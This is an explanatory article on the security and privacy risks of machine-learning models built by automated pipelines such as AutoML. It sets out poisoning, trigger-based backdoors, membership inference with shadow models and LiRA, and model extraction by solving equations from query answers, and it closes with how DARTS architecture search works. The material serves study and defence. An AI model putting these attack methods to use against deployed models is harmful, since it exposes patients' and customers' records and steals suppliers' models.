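# Security and privacy risks of machine-learning models built by automated pipelines

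## How automated pipelines build models, and how models are attacked

Machine learning lets a computer make predictions from past examples, called training data, instead of from rules that a programmer writes. The result is a model, a set of numbers (parameters) that turn a new case into a prediction. Building a good model has usually required a specialist to clean the data, pick a type of model and adjust its settings by trial and error. An automated pipeline is any system that does this work for the user, taking in data and returning a deployable model that the user did not design. The best-known kind is AutoML (automated machine learning), software that chooses and tunes the preprocessing, model type and settings for a dataset with little human input.

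Models have security and privacy weaknesses separate from those of the computers they run on. An attacker may be able to find out whose records were in the training data, plant hidden behaviour in the model, or copy it. Hand-built models have these weaknesses too, but the specialist who built one knows roughly what went into it and how to check it for problems. The user of an automated pipeline often knows neither. For each attack, a useful question is therefore whether automation causes the risk or only hides it.

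### From a spreadsheet to a working model

Suppose a clinic wants to predict which patients will miss their appointments. Its manager, who has no training in machine learning, has a spreadsheet of 20,000 past appointments. Each row gives the patient's age and postcode, the days between booking and visit, the number of earlier missed visits, and whether the patient came. *SageMaker Autopilot*, the documentation for Amazon Web Services' AutoML feature, describes the steps that turn a file like this into a running service. Other tools follow much the same order.

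The manager uploads the file and picks the column to predict. The screen shows the columns and perhaps a summary of each, but not where copies of the file end up, how long the supplier keeps them, or which of the supplier's staff can open them. The clinic has to rely on the contract for that information.

The software then preprocesses the data. It identifies the type of problem (here, a yes-or-no prediction), fills in missing values, puts numbers on a common scale and selects which columns to use. The manager sees only a progress bar, so she will probably not notice if the tool drops the postcode column or fills 900 blank ages with an average. For tables like hers, Autopilot does generate notebooks containing the code it used, so anyone who can read the code can check what it did.

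The software then splits the rows, say 16,000 for training and 4,000 held back for validation, and starts its search. Each candidate is a complete recipe: a way of preparing the data, a type of model, and a choice of hyperparameters, the settings that someone must fix before training starts (how deep a decision tree may grow, for instance). To compare recipes, many tools use k-fold cross-validation. They cut the training rows into k equal parts, train on all but one, score the result on the part left out, and repeat until each part has had its turn. Starkova and Howley (2026), in *CoAutoML*, describe the goal as finding the recipe with the lowest cross-validated loss, where loss is a penalty for wrong predictions. In symbols, the tool looks for the recipe p that minimises

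(1/k) × [L₁(p) + L₂(p) + … + Lₖ(p)],

where Lᵢ(p) is the loss on part i of a model trained on the other parts. Nothing else enters the formula. A recipe that memorises patients' records, or that an attacker could easily fool, suffers no penalty unless it also predicts badly.

The search produces a leaderboard, which ranks the candidate models by score. The clinic's top-ranked model is right on 86% of the validation rows. If 80% of patients turn up anyway, that is only six percentage points better than a model that predicts "will attend" for everybody. Autopilot also supplies a confusion matrix (a count of each kind of right and wrong answer), performance curves, and a report on how much each column influenced the predictions, but the manager may not be able to use them.

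Finally, the clinic deploys the model. Autopilot can set up an endpoint, an address where the booking system sends a new appointment and gets back a prediction. Some tools let the user export the model as a file instead, which gives anyone who has the file access to the model's parameters. Once the model is deployed, the manager sees its predictions, but not who else is sending queries or what third-party code runs alongside it, unless someone sets up logging and reads the logs. *A Multivocal Literature Review on the Benefits and Limitations of Industry-Leading AutoML* (Quaranta, Azevedo and colleagues, 2025) lists continuous monitoring as the last stage of a normal workflow, since accuracy falls when new data drift away from the old.

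### Four kinds of pipeline in 2026

The clinic used a cloud training service, in which the supplier's computers hold the data, run the search and often host the finished model. Amazon now steers newcomers to SageMaker Canvas, a no-code application that AWS's *Automated ML, no-code, or low-code* pitches at "analysts and citizen data scientists". Google has reorganised its offering around generative AI, and its Vertex AI platform, which includes AutoML, has become the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, according to AI Magazine's *Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* (2026). Google Cloud's list of discontinued features shows that AutoML for text and for video both shut down in mid-2025, and Google directs their users to tuning its Gemini models. For tables and images, the list includes only the legacy versions. It also includes Vertex Explainable AI, Google's tool for explaining predictions,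 which closes in March 2027. Google suggests replacing it with open-source libraries, which are better suited to people who write code than to the clinic's manager.

Open-source tabular AutoML runs the same kind of search on the user's own machine, so the data can stay on site. Auto-sklearn and TPOT are well-known research tools that do this. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), a study of AutoML in human resources, picked eight prominent AutoML products from web searches. Five were desktop programs, two of them open source (H2O and KNIME), and three ran in the cloud. All eight had a graphical interface. According to the study, there is no reliable count of their users. A tabular foundation model is a newer alternative that doesn't need the search. Its supplier pretrains it, and it takes the clinic's labelled rows as input and predicts without retraining.

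Neural architecture search (NAS), or architecture search, automates the narrower job of finding a neural network's layout (how many layers it has, of what types, and how they connect). It often does this by searching for one small cell and stacking copies of it. Quaranta and colleagues treat it as a very specialised branch of AutoML. A clinic with a spreadsheet would seldom use it directly, but could well use an image model whose layout came from such a search.

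A user can describe a task in words to an AI coding agent, a language model that writes the training code, runs it and reports back. In May 2026, Amazon added an agent to its cloud training service and advertised a cut from months of work to days or hours (AWS, *Amazon SageMaker AI launches AI agent experience for model customization*, 2026). Agents now run inside cloud services as well as on programmers' laptops. The clinic's manager could in principle read every line an agent wrote, which most cloud services don't allow. In practice, she would be trusting code that no human had checked, along with any outside packages the agent installed.

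### Who can attack whom

This section distinguishes four parties. The data holder is the person or organisation whose data trains the model. The supplier provides the training code, service, base model or architecture. The deployer puts the finished model to use. An outside attacker has no role in building the model and usually reaches it through the same interface as everyone else. The clinic is both data holder and deployer, which is common, but the two are no longer the same party when several clinics pool their records or one sells its model to another. The patients have none of these roles, but they bear much of the harm if their records leak.

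*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the standard reference for definitions of the attacks. It sorts them by when they happen and what the attacker controls.

Two attacks happen while the model is being built. Poisoning corrupts the training data to damage or steer the resulting model. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular code in a booking note. An attacker can plant one by poisoning the data or by altering the training code or the model itself.

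The other attacks target a finished model. In evasion, the attacker changes an input slightly so that the model misclassifies it. In membership inference, the attacker works out from the model whether a given record was in its training data. This can do harm by revealing a person's diagnosis, for example, if the training data came only from patients with a rare disease. In model extraction, the attacker copies a model's behaviour or parameters by querying it.

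Any party except the victim can be the adversary, as the clinic's case shows.

| Attack | Adversary | Victim | How it might go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Another data holder | The clinic, as deployer | A partner practice adds false attendance records to a shared dataset, so the joint model favours its patients |
| Backdoor | Supplier | The clinic, as deployer | The training code teaches the model to predict "will attend" whenever a certain code appears |
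| Evasion | Outside attacker | The clinic, as deployer | A patient likely to miss a visit alters booking details until the model predicts attendance |
| Membership inference | Another deployer | The patients, and the clinic as data holder | A company that buys the exported model tests whether a named person was a patient |
| Model extraction | The clinic, as deployer | Supplier | The clinic queries a rented model until it has a copy and stops paying |

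The difficulty of an attack depends heavily on the attacker's access to the model. An attacker with black-box access can only send queries and read the answers, while one with white-box access has the model's parameters. Vassilev and colleagues reserve the term "white-box" for full knowledge of the system, including its training data. Exporting a model gives white-box access to anyone who obtains the file. A supplier that hosts the model has white-box access from the start and also controls the source code.

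One standard measure of an attack is its success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim. Researchers need to compare this rate with a baseline. If the clinic's model predicts "will attend" for 80% of ordinary patients, a trigger that produces "will attend" 80% of the time has had no effect.

Membership inference attacks usually score each record and classify those with high scores as members of the training data. In the simplest widely used version, which Vassilev and colleagues credit to Yeom and co-workers, the attacker checks the model's loss on the record. Training lowers the loss on training records, so a loss below their average suggests a member. The usual summary of an attack's performance is the AUC (area under the ROC curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to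 guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. An AUC near 0.5 is only partly reassuring, because it averages over everyone and can hide an attack that identifies a few people with near certainty.

The overfitting gap is accuracy on the training data minus accuracy on unseen data. A large gap means the model has learned its training examples too closely, which membership inference attacks can exploit.

### What is known of the users

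The fullest account of how people use AutoML in practice is *AutoML in The Wild* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2023), which is based on interviews with 19 users between May and July 2022. Most were engineers, data scientists or researchers. They had between two and sixteen years' experience of machine learning, and ten used only in-house platforms. They were more experienced than the novices to whom AutoML is advertised, so what they could do is best read as an upper limit on what the clinic's manager could do.

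Participants ran into three obstacles. The first was that they could not customise the tools. One participant found that a speech service transcribed "7 to 9" as "729", so she told the people in her study to say "7 to 9 AM" instead. Others added knowledge of their industry to the objective that the search optimised, or built their own AutoML tools.

Lack of transparency came next. Two participants called AutoML a "double black-box" because it automates the building of something already opaque. One recalled a platform that reported only precision. People coped by plotting their own charts, watching how the error changed during training, or checking results by hand. An engineer at an insurance company compared each new credit-scoring model with the old one and distrusted large differences. This is a sensible check that would catch some crude tampering, but it requires an old model.

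Thirteen of the 19 participants also raised privacy concerns, which earlier studies of AutoML users had not identified. They worried about both uploading data and the finished model; one software engineer pointed out that parameters passed from one hospital to another might reveal the first hospital's data. Seven participants limited or masked the data they put into the tool, and two mentioned technical protections such as federated learning, which trains a model without gathering the data in one place. Two relied on contracts. Participants disagreed about cloud platforms. A researcher at a healthcare company would not upload private data at all, while one at a start-up trusted Amazon's security staff more than his own server. None of the workarounds that Sun and colleagues list involves checking for a backdoor or measuring how much information a finished model leaks.

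Sun and colleagues expected less expert users to find fewer workarounds and to trust the tools too much. Later work on novices supports the first expectation better than the second. In *Engineering Trustworthy Automation*, Thys, Vanacken and Rovelo Ruiz (2025) had 24 people build text classifiers with a one-click prototype. Eight had never trained a model before. All 24 succeeded, and 17 said they would deploy what they had built, most often because its accuracy or F1 score (a measure that combines two kinds of error) was high. Novices rated their understanding of the evaluation metrics at a median of 2.5 out of 5, compared with 5 for experienced users. They also reported less trust and understanding overall. Since only eight participants were novices, at least nine of the 17 who would deploy had trained models before, so beginners are evidently not the only ones who treat a high score as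 sufficient reason to deploy. The sample was small and the deployment question was hypothetical. The seven who refused gave good reasons; one, for example, could not tell whether the test data resembled the training data too closely.

Many non-experts already judged models by percentage accuracy alone when Yang, Suh and colleagues (2018) studied them for *Grounding Interactive Machine Learning Tool Design in How Non-Experts Actually Build Models*. The researchers interviewed 14 people without formal training who were building models for their own purposes, along with 10 consultants, and surveyed 98 more non-experts. Relying on accuracy alone led to flawed models being put into use, and none of the 14 doubted that their models were valid.

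Language models have made it easier to build machine-learning models but have helped less with checking them. *Evaluation of Large Language Model-Driven AutoML in Data and Model Management* (2025) tested a conversational system on 15 people of mixed backgrounds, and both newcomers and experienced users could complete image and text classification tasks with it. But when Starkova and Howley asked 16 novices for the information that one such tool needs before it can start, none correctly identified an evaluation metric. Khurana et al. (2026) argue in *Designing Accessible and Rigorous ML Experiments* that people who receive an automatically built pipeline still need to know what it did and whether the result is valid for their task.

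It is unclear how many true novices deploy models this way. Quaranta and colleagues reviewed 162 academic and industry sources from 2017 to 2022, found 18 benefits and 25 limitations, and concluded that the tools add to expertise but still require skilled users. Thys and colleagues also cite studies in which the users were mainly expert data scientists. These findings largely predate coding agents, and they describe who used the tools but don't show who will run the models later.

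### Why test accuracy misses the attacks

Test accuracy is the share of correct answers on held-back rows of ordinary data. In an evasion attack, the attacker chooses the input. The clinic's 86% is an average over patients who were not trying to fool the model, so it can't be used to predict the result for a patient who is.

A supplier's backdoor goes undetected for a similar reason. If none of the 4,000 validation rows contains the trigger, the hidden behaviour never runs during the test, and a backdoored model can score exactly as well as a clean one.

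If a backdoor enters through the data, validation can favour the model that learns it. Suppose an attacker has slipped 200 poisoned rows into the clinic's 20,000, each with the trigger and the label "will attend". A random split sends about 40 of them to the validation set. A model that has learned the trigger is scored as correct on all 40, because validation treats the attacker's labels as the right answers. A model that has ignored the trigger may get many of them wrong and lose up to one percentage point of accuracy. On a close leaderboard, that is enough for the search to select the backdoored model.

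Membership inference depends on a comparison that test accuracy leaves out. Take a crude attacker who knows a record's true label and guesses "member" whenever the model predicts that label. Among equal numbers of members and non-members, the attacker is right about members as often as the model is right on training data, and right about non-members as often as the model is wrong on unseen data. The attacker's accuracy is therefore

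½ × (training accuracy + 1 − test accuracy) = ½ + ½ × (overfitting gap).

Two candidates tie on the clinic's leaderboard at 86%. One scores 88% on its training rows, and the attacker is right 51% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. The other has memorised its training rows and scores 100% on them, so the attacker is right 57% of the time. Stronger attacks that use the model's confidence can do better than this formula predicts, so even a small gap between training and leaderboard scores does not prove a model safe.

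Model extraction depends on how many queries the interface allows and how much each answer reveals. The model's accuracy has little effect on extraction, and higher accuracy mainly makes the model more worth copying.

The one exception is poisoning that aims to ruin a model for everyone, which Vassilev and colleagues note usually does show up in standard metrics because performance drops sharply. Even then, somebody has to know what the score should have been. An organisation that retrains a model every month would notice the drop, but the clinic, building its first model, would see a low score on a leaderboard and might reasonably conclude that missed appointments are hard to predict.

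## What queries revealed about models trained by Google's, Amazon's and BigML's services

In 2016, Google and Amazon each ran a service that trained a model on a customer's table of data but gave the customer almost no information about the model. Google's Prediction API had no settings. Amazon Machine Learning let customers adjust a few, such as the number of training passes over the data, but they couldn't choose the type of model. Customers of either service couldn't download the model. They and anyone they gave access to could only send it queries.

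Two studies from that year tested how much an attacker could learn from the answers to ordinary queries alone. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) worked out whose records were in the training data, the first attack of this kind on machine-learning models. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) copied entire models from Amazon and a smaller company, BigML.

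### Working out who was in the training data

Models tend to be more confident about records they trained on than about new ones. The services returned a probability for every class (every possible answer), so an attacker could see this confidence. But it is hard to tell how much confidence suggests that a record was in the training data. A model may assign a 95% probability to one class for a shopper because it memorised her record or because her habits are easy to classify.

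Shokri and colleagues solved this problem with shadow models. These are imitations of the target model that the attacker trains, so the attacker knows exactly which records went into each one. The attack has five steps:

1. The attacker gathers records that resemble the target's training data and draws pairs of sets from them, one set for training and an equally large one to hold back.
2. The attacker uploads each training set to the service that built the target. There is no need to know what type of model comes back, because the service will probably treat similar data in a similar way.
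3. The attacker queries each shadow model with both of its sets, and labels the answers "in" for training records and "out" for the rest.
4. The attacker trains an attack model on these labelled answers, so that it learns to tell "in" from "out". Shokri and colleagues trained a separate one for each class, since patterns of confidence differ between classes.
5. The attacker sends the record of interest to the target and passes the answer to the attack model.

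The first step is the hardest for a real attacker. In their main test, the researchers used real records that came from the same source as the target's data but did not overlap with it. They then tried three substitutes for these records. One was noisy real data, with 10% or 20% of the values replaced at random. Another was invented shoppers, created by drawing each product independently using only population statistics, such as the share of shoppers who buy it.

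The last method needs no outside data, because the attacker uses the target model itself to generate the records. The attacker starts with a random record, changes some of its values, and keeps the change if it raises the model's confidence that the record belongs to a chosen class. Once the confidence is high enough, the record joins the synthetic dataset. This took 156 queries per record on average, so the 30,000 records in the experiment needed about 4.7 million queries, which a supplier that monitored its logs might well notice.

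The retail test used a public set of 197,324 shopping histories. Each listed which of 600 products a person had bought, and the models had to assign the person to one of 100 shopping styles. Shokri and colleagues trained the target models on 10,000 of these records and ran the attack on equal numbers of members (records used in training) and non-members, so guessing would be right half the time. The median precision across the 100 classes was 94% for Google's model and 74% for Amazon's with default settings. Precision here is the share of records flagged as members that were members, though the paper's summary calls these figures accuracy. The attack also found nearly all the members.

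When the attack used synthetic records generated by querying Google's model, its overall precision was still 90%, but it found only 53% of the training set's members. Precision fell below 10% for a few classes. These classes had very few training records, and the search could not produce realistic examples of them. Synthetic records built from product statistics gave 80% precision and found 99% of members, so rough knowledge of the population was arguably more useful to an attacker than millions of queries.

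The hospital test is closer to the harm people worry about. Shokri and colleagues took public discharge records from Texas, which include diagnoses and causes of injury such as drug misuse, and had Google's service train a model on 10,000 of them to predict each patient's main procedure. They report attack precision of over 70%, but that figure applies to about half of the 100 procedures, and precision across all of them was 66%. It was above 85% for more than 20 procedures, so a patient's risk depended a lot on which procedure they had.

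The number of classes also mattered. When the researchers regrouped the same shoppers into two styles instead of 100, precision against Google's model fell to 50.5%, no better than guessing. A two-class model gives an attacker only one useful number, since the two probabilities add up to one. This attack would probably have failed against the clinic's model of missed appointments, which also has two classes, though stronger later attacks might have worked.

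### Why Google's model leaked more than Amazon's

All three cloud models in the retail test had overfitted badly.

| Service and settings | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on unseen data | Overfitting gap | Median precision of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 99.9% | 65.6% | 34.3 points | 94% |
| Amazon, default | 94.1% | 46.8% | 47.3 points | 74% |
| Amazon, more passes over the data | 100% | 50.4% | 49.6 points | 84% |

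Between the two Amazon models, the one with the larger gap leaked more. But Google's model leaked the most and had the smallest gap, so the gap doesn't fully explain the leakage. Shokri and colleagues concluded that a model's type and structure also affect how much it memorizes. The probabilities revealed far more than right and wrong answers alone would have. An attacker who guessed "member" whenever Google's model was right would have had a precision of 99.9 / (99.9 + 65.6), or about 60%.

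Automation was partly responsible. The researchers also trained their own neural network on the same records. It was slightly more accurate on unseen shoppers (67.0%) than Google's model, with less than half the gap between its accuracy on training records and on unseen ones. Google's customers therefore gained no accuracy from the memorisation, and they had no setting to reduce it. They could have detected it by holding back some rows and comparing the model's accuracy on those with its accuracy on the rows they had uploaded. But they had to know to check, and according to Shokri and colleagues, neither Google nor Amazon warned customers about overfitting.

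Hand-built models were also vulnerable. To test defences, the researchers built another network for the retail data, and their attack on it was right 92% of the time. Returning only the three most likely classes made no difference. Rounding the probabilities to one decimal place reduced the attack's accuracy to 89%, and returning the predicted class with no probabilities reduced it to 66%, which is still well above guessing.

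Regularisation, which penalises large parameters during training, worked better. At a moderate strength it cut the attack's accuracy to 77% and raised the model's accuracy on unseen shoppers from 66% to 72%. At ten times that strength the attack was hardly better than guessing (53%), but the model's accuracy fell to 63%. On the hospital data, the setting that stopped the attack cut the model's accuracy from 55% to 35%. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on the influence of any one record, protects against such attacks by design but can also reduce accuracy. The search formula in the previous section has no term for leakage, but Shokri and colleagues recommended that services consider it as well as accuracy when they choose a model for a customer.

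### Copying a model with a few queries

Tramèr and colleagues showed that copying can be a matter of school algebra. Their simplest target was logistic regression, the type of model that Amazon's service used. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant called the bias, and converts the total into a probability p. With inputs x, weights w and bias b, the conversion can be reversed:

log(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b.

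Each answer from the model gives the attacker one linear equation. A model with d inputs has d weights and one bias, so d + 1 queries are enough to find them all, provided that no query is redundant. For example, if a model has two inputs, weights (2, −1) and a bias of 0.5, the attacker can find all three values with three such queries.

| Query | Probability returned | log(p / (1 − p)) | What the attacker learns |
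|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.6225 | 0.5 | b = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.9241 | 2.5 | first weight = 2.5 − 0.5 = 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0.3775 | −0.5 | second weight = −0.5 − 0.5 = −1 |

Copying this model would take three queries even if the owner had trained it on a million rows, because the number of queries needed doesn't depend on the size of the training set.

Models on Amazon's real service were a little harder to copy because the service transformed the data before training. By default, it sorted each numeric column into bins. The researchers found the edges of the bins by changing one input gradually and noting where the output jumped. The edges also revealed something about how the training data was distributed. Amazon accepted queries with missing values, which helped the researchers isolate one unknown at a time. They used 1,485 queries to copy a model that predicted income from census data,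 which took two and a half minutes and cost 15 cents. The copy agreed with the original on every input they tested. They attacked only models in their own accounts.

BigML let its customers charge other people for predictions from their decision trees, which apply a series of tests to an input and end at a "leaf" that holds the prediction. BigML returned a confidence value with each prediction, and this value often differed from leaf to leaf. An attacker could use it to recognise a leaf, then vary one input at a time to find the tests that led there. Reconstructing a credit-decision tree with 26 leaves took 1,150 queries and about ten minutes.

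Copying a model can also help an attacker who wants its training data. An earlier attack had reconstructed recognisable faces from a face-recognition model, but would have needed around 800,000 queries to do so for all 40 people in it. Tramèr and colleagues made an approximate copy of the model with 41,216 queries and ran the reconstruction on the copy. Shokri and colleagues object that this kind of reconstruction produces an average of a class, which looks like a person only when all the images in the class show that person. It doesn't reveal whether any particular photograph was in the training data.

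Hiding some of the output slows copying but doesn't prevent it. Rounding probabilities to four or five decimal places had no effect on the equation-solving attacks, but rounding to two or three weakened them. In the example above, rounding to two places would give the attacker weights of about (1.95, −0.98) and a bias of 0.49, which is a good copy for most purposes. When a service returned only the predicted class, copying the simpler models took 50 to 100 times as many queries.

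BigML responded in a blog post, *Hype or Reality?* (atakancetinsoy, 2016), that its customers could already download their own models and that none of them was charging others for predictions. An owner who did want to charge could make copying too expensive by raising the price, and BigML could detect and slow down systematic queries. The reply is convincing for BigML at the time, because its customers had almost no prediction revenue to lose. Raising the price is a weaker answer, because honest customers would pay it too. BigML acknowledged that the research was more relevant to services like Amazon's, which charged customers for using their own models.

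Google shut down its Prediction API in 2018, and Amazon no longer accepts new users for Amazon Machine Learning. The 2016 percentages can't be assumed to hold for the services that replaced them, which may use different model types and defaults. But an attacker can try the same methods on any service that returns probabilities.

### What 94% means when few candidates are members

Shokri and colleagues tested equal numbers of members and non-members, but a real attacker would rarely find them evenly split. Suppose an attacker has the records of 10,000 people, of whom 100 (1%) were in the training data. The attack has a true-positive rate of 94%, so it flags 94 of the 100 members. Its false-positive rate is 6%, so it also flags 594 of the 9,900 non-members. Only 94 of the 688 people it flags, or about 14%, are members.

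These invented rates are close to the real ones. The overall results for Google's retail model imply a false-positive rate of about 7%. A 14% chance of membership is still much higher than 1%, and might interest an insurer deciding which customers to investigate, but it is far from proof that any individual is a member. The attack would be more reliable with a better list of candidates. If 10% of them were members, 64% of the people it identified as members would be.

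The false-positive rate matters most when members are rare. In a list of 10,000 people that includes 100 members, an attack that finds 10% of members and flags 0.1% of non-members would pick out 10 members and about 10 non-members. It would miss 90 members, but about half of the people it flagged would be members.

For this reason, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argued in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* that researchers should report an attack's true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. They compared two hypothetical attacks with the same average accuracy. One identifies a known 0.1% of users perfectly and guesses at random about everyone else, while the other is right 50.05% of the time for any user. Only the first is a serious threat.

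Real attacks can have the same problem. Carlini and colleagues trained an image classifier and ran the simple attack from the previous section, which treats a low loss as a sign of membership. The attack was right 60% of the time on a balanced set, but only 48% of the time on the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where it should be most accurate. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it found no members. Many images are so easy that a model has a low loss on them whether or not it trained on them.

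### Comparing confidences one record at a time

*Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) notes that early attacks applied one confidence threshold to every record, and that they become much stronger when the threshold is calibrated to how confident a model would normally be about each record.

Carlini and colleagues did this with the likelihood-ratio attack, known as LiRA. The attacker trains many shadow models, some with the record in their training data and some without, and notes how much probability each gives to the record's correct class. The attacker converts each probability into a score, s = log(p / (1 − p)), the same formula that unlocked logistic regression. These scores roughly follow a bell curve, so the attacker fits one curve to the "in" models and another to the "out" models. The last step is to query the target and calculate

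likelihood ratio = (height of the "in" curve at s) / (height of the "out" curve at s).

A high ratio suggests that the record was in the training data. In an invented example where all the curves have a standard deviation of 1, the target gives the correct class a probability of 97%, a score of 3.48, for each of two patients. The first patient is unusual. Models that haven't seen her record average a score of 1, or 73% confidence, while models that have seen it average 4, or 98%. The ratio is about 19, which is strong evidence that she was in the training data. The second patient is so typical that the averages are 3.5 for models that haven't seen his record and 4 for models that have. His ratio is about 0.9, so the same output reveals almost nothing about whether he was in the training data. The probability of membership also depends on the base rate. If 1% of candidates are members, a ratio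 of 19 raises the chance that the first patient is one to about 16%.

At low false-positive rates, LiRA found ten times as many members as earlier attacks. The original version required a lot of computation because it used up to 256 shadow models. A lighter version trains shadow models only without the record and checks whether the target model's confidence is unusually high compared with theirs. Researchers can also use LiRA's likelihood ratio to rank people by risk, and *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (2026) examines how reliable such scores are for individual records.

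### How well the attacks hold up in 2026

Recent work suggests that good training removes much of the risk. Rahmani, Jafari Siavoshani and Rohban (2026), in *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective*, ran LiRA on more than 1,000 image classifiers with the same architecture. Without data augmentation (adding altered copies of images, such as cropped or mirrored versions), a classifier was 100% accurate on its training images and 77% accurate on unseen ones, and the attack found 19.56% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. With several kinds of augmentation combined, accuracy on unseen images rose to 89% and the attack found only 0.18% of members, close to the 0.1% expected from guessing.

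The overfitting gap predicted risk better than accuracy on unseen data. Carlini and colleagues had found that more accurate models could be more vulnerable. Rahmani and colleagues suspect this was because the models in that comparison had been trained on different data. But even among models with the same gap, the attack's success varied by as much as tenfold.

Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, tested LiRA on four datasets, including the retail data from 2016. They trained the targets to avoid overfitting, assumed that at most 10% of candidates were members, and made the attacker choose thresholds without seeing the target's training data. Under these conditions, the attack's precision often fell from nearly perfect to much lower levels. When the researchers repeated the training, the ranking of records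 by risk was more stable than the set of people flagged, which changed so much that an auditor who runs the attack once could protect the wrong people.

This is fairly good news for automated pipelines, because software can tune the settings that limit overfitting. Jebreel and colleagues assume that the model owner may do so. A pipeline with sensible defaults could leak less than a model built by a careless specialist. Users still have to trust that the supplier chose such defaults, or else compare training and test performance. The ratio of test loss to training loss closely tracked LiRA's success, and it is trivial to compute for anyone who can get both losses.

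Risk can enter at other stages too. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) varied the data, the network's architecture, the training method and the later adjustments one at a time. The standard model was an image classifier with 100 classes and an overfitting gap of 38 points. The attack with the best average was right 82% of the time on a balanced set but found only about 9% of the training set's members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Mislabelling 10% of the training images widened the gap to 51 points and raised the attack's accuracy to 87%, because the model had to memorise the wrong labels. Someone who uploads a messy spreadsheet may therefore increase the privacy risk as well as reduce the model's accuracy.

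Chen and colleagues also distinguish an auditor, who knows the true members and can tune an attack on them, from an attacker who doesn't. Without that knowledge, LiRA's accuracy fell from 74% to 67%, while an attack that estimates a threshold for each record stayed at about 81%. LiRA probably did poorly because Chen and colleagues used only five shadow models. Jebreel and colleagues report that rival attacks don't beat LiRA when the attacker can train more than 128, so the best attack depends on the number of shadow models.

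Designing an attack used to take an expert, but language models can now do part of the work. In *Automated Membership Inference Attacks (AutoMIA)* (Tran, Kotevska and Xiong, 2026), AI agents propose a way of scoring records, write the code, test it and use the results to improve the next attempt. After up to 100 attempts, the system raised the AUC of an attack on a small language model from 0.547 to 0.730 for text from research papers. It did about as well without a human-designed attack to start from.

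The improvement looks smaller by the stricter measure, the share of members found at a false-positive rate of 1%. That share rose only from 6% to 8% for the research papers, though it rose from 2% to 13% for computer code. The agents also need a set of known members and non-members to practise on, which an outside attacker may not have. Some of the other results may not reflect memorisation. In one test on models that handle images and text, the members and non-members were different kinds of pictures. The new attack reached an AUC of 0.770, but a classifier that used only the images and never queried the model reached 0.944.

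Tran and colleagues tested language, reasoning and vision-language models, so the gains they report may not hold for a model built from a spreadsheet. AttackPilot, a system they cite, is closer to the clinic's situation. It uses agents to run inference attacks on machine-learning services. It is designed only to match existing attacks, but it automates much of the engineering that Shokri and colleagues had to do by hand.

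## Are automatically searched networks easier to attack?

Rahmani and colleagues attacked image classifiers that all had the same architecture, so their results can't show whether some architectures leak more than others. In automated pipelines, software can choose the architecture too. If architecture search tends to pick ones that are easy to attack, automation creates a risk that hand-built models don't share.

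Two studies tested this and got conflicting results. *On the Security Risks of AutoML* (Pang, Xi and colleagues, 2021) found that networks whose layout came from an automated search were more vulnerable than hand-designed ones to five kinds of attack. *On the Privacy Risks of Cell-Based NAS Architectures* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found the opposite for membership inference, and attributed the difference to how the earlier study chose its test images.

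### How a search designs a network

An image classifier passes a picture through a long series of operations. A convolution slides a small filter across the picture to detect patterns such as edges. Pooling replaces each small patch with its average or highest value. A skip connection passes the data on unchanged. A person or a program must choose which operations to use and how to connect them. Searching over whole networks takes a lot of computation, so most methods search only for a small cell that the network repeats.

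Two early searches took 2,000 and 3,150 days of processor time to design classifiers for CIFAR10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. *DARTS* (Liu, Simonyan and Yang, 2018) cut this to a few days and became the best-known method of its kind.

A DARTS cell for images is a graph with seven nodes. Two nodes take in the outputs of the previous two cells, four in the middle process them, and the last one joins the results. Each connection between nodes applies one operation, and each middle node adds up what arrives from earlier nodes:

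x(j) = sum, over all earlier nodes i, of o(i,j) applied to x(i).

Fourteen connections could lead into the middle nodes, and each could carry any of eight operations, including "zero", which means no connection. The finished cell keeps only two connections into each middle node. DARTS designs two such cells, a normal cell that preserves the image's size and a reduction cell that shrinks it. According to Huang and colleagues, there are about 10¹⁸ possible designs, far too many to train one by one.

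DARTS gets round this by putting a blend of all the operations on every connection. Each operation has a score a, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to one:

share of an operation = exp(a) / (sum of exp(a) over all the operations).

For example, if a connection has three candidates, a convolution with a score of 1, a skip connection with 1.5 and pooling with 0, their shares are 33%, 55% and 12%. If the search stopped there, it would keep the skip connection and discard the other two.

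Because the scores can change by tiny amounts, software can tune them by gradient descent, the same method that trains a network's parameters. It works out which small change would reduce the loss fastest (the gradient gives this direction), makes the change, and repeats. DARTS has two sets of numbers to tune in this way. It adjusts the parameters w to fit the training images, and the architecture scores, written together as α, to do well on separate validation images. One problem sits inside the other:

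find the α that minimises L_val(w*(α), α), where w*(α) is the w that minimises L_train(w, α).

Solving this exactly would mean training a network to completion every time α changed. DARTS takes a shortcut and looks only one training step ahead:

w*(α) ≈ w − ξ × (gradient of L_train with respect to w),

where ξ is the size of the step. A cheaper version sets ξ to zero and skips even that step.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the effect with a toy problem that has one parameter, w, and one score, α. The training loss is (w − α)² and the validation loss is αw − 2α + 1. Full training always makes w equal to α, so the validation loss becomes (α − 1)² and the best choice is α = 1, with a loss of 0. A search with ξ = 0 ignores the effect of α on w and settles at α = 2, with a loss of 1. With ξ = 0.5, a single step happens to complete the training, so the search finds α = 1. In a real network with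 millions of parameters, one step falls far short of completing the training.

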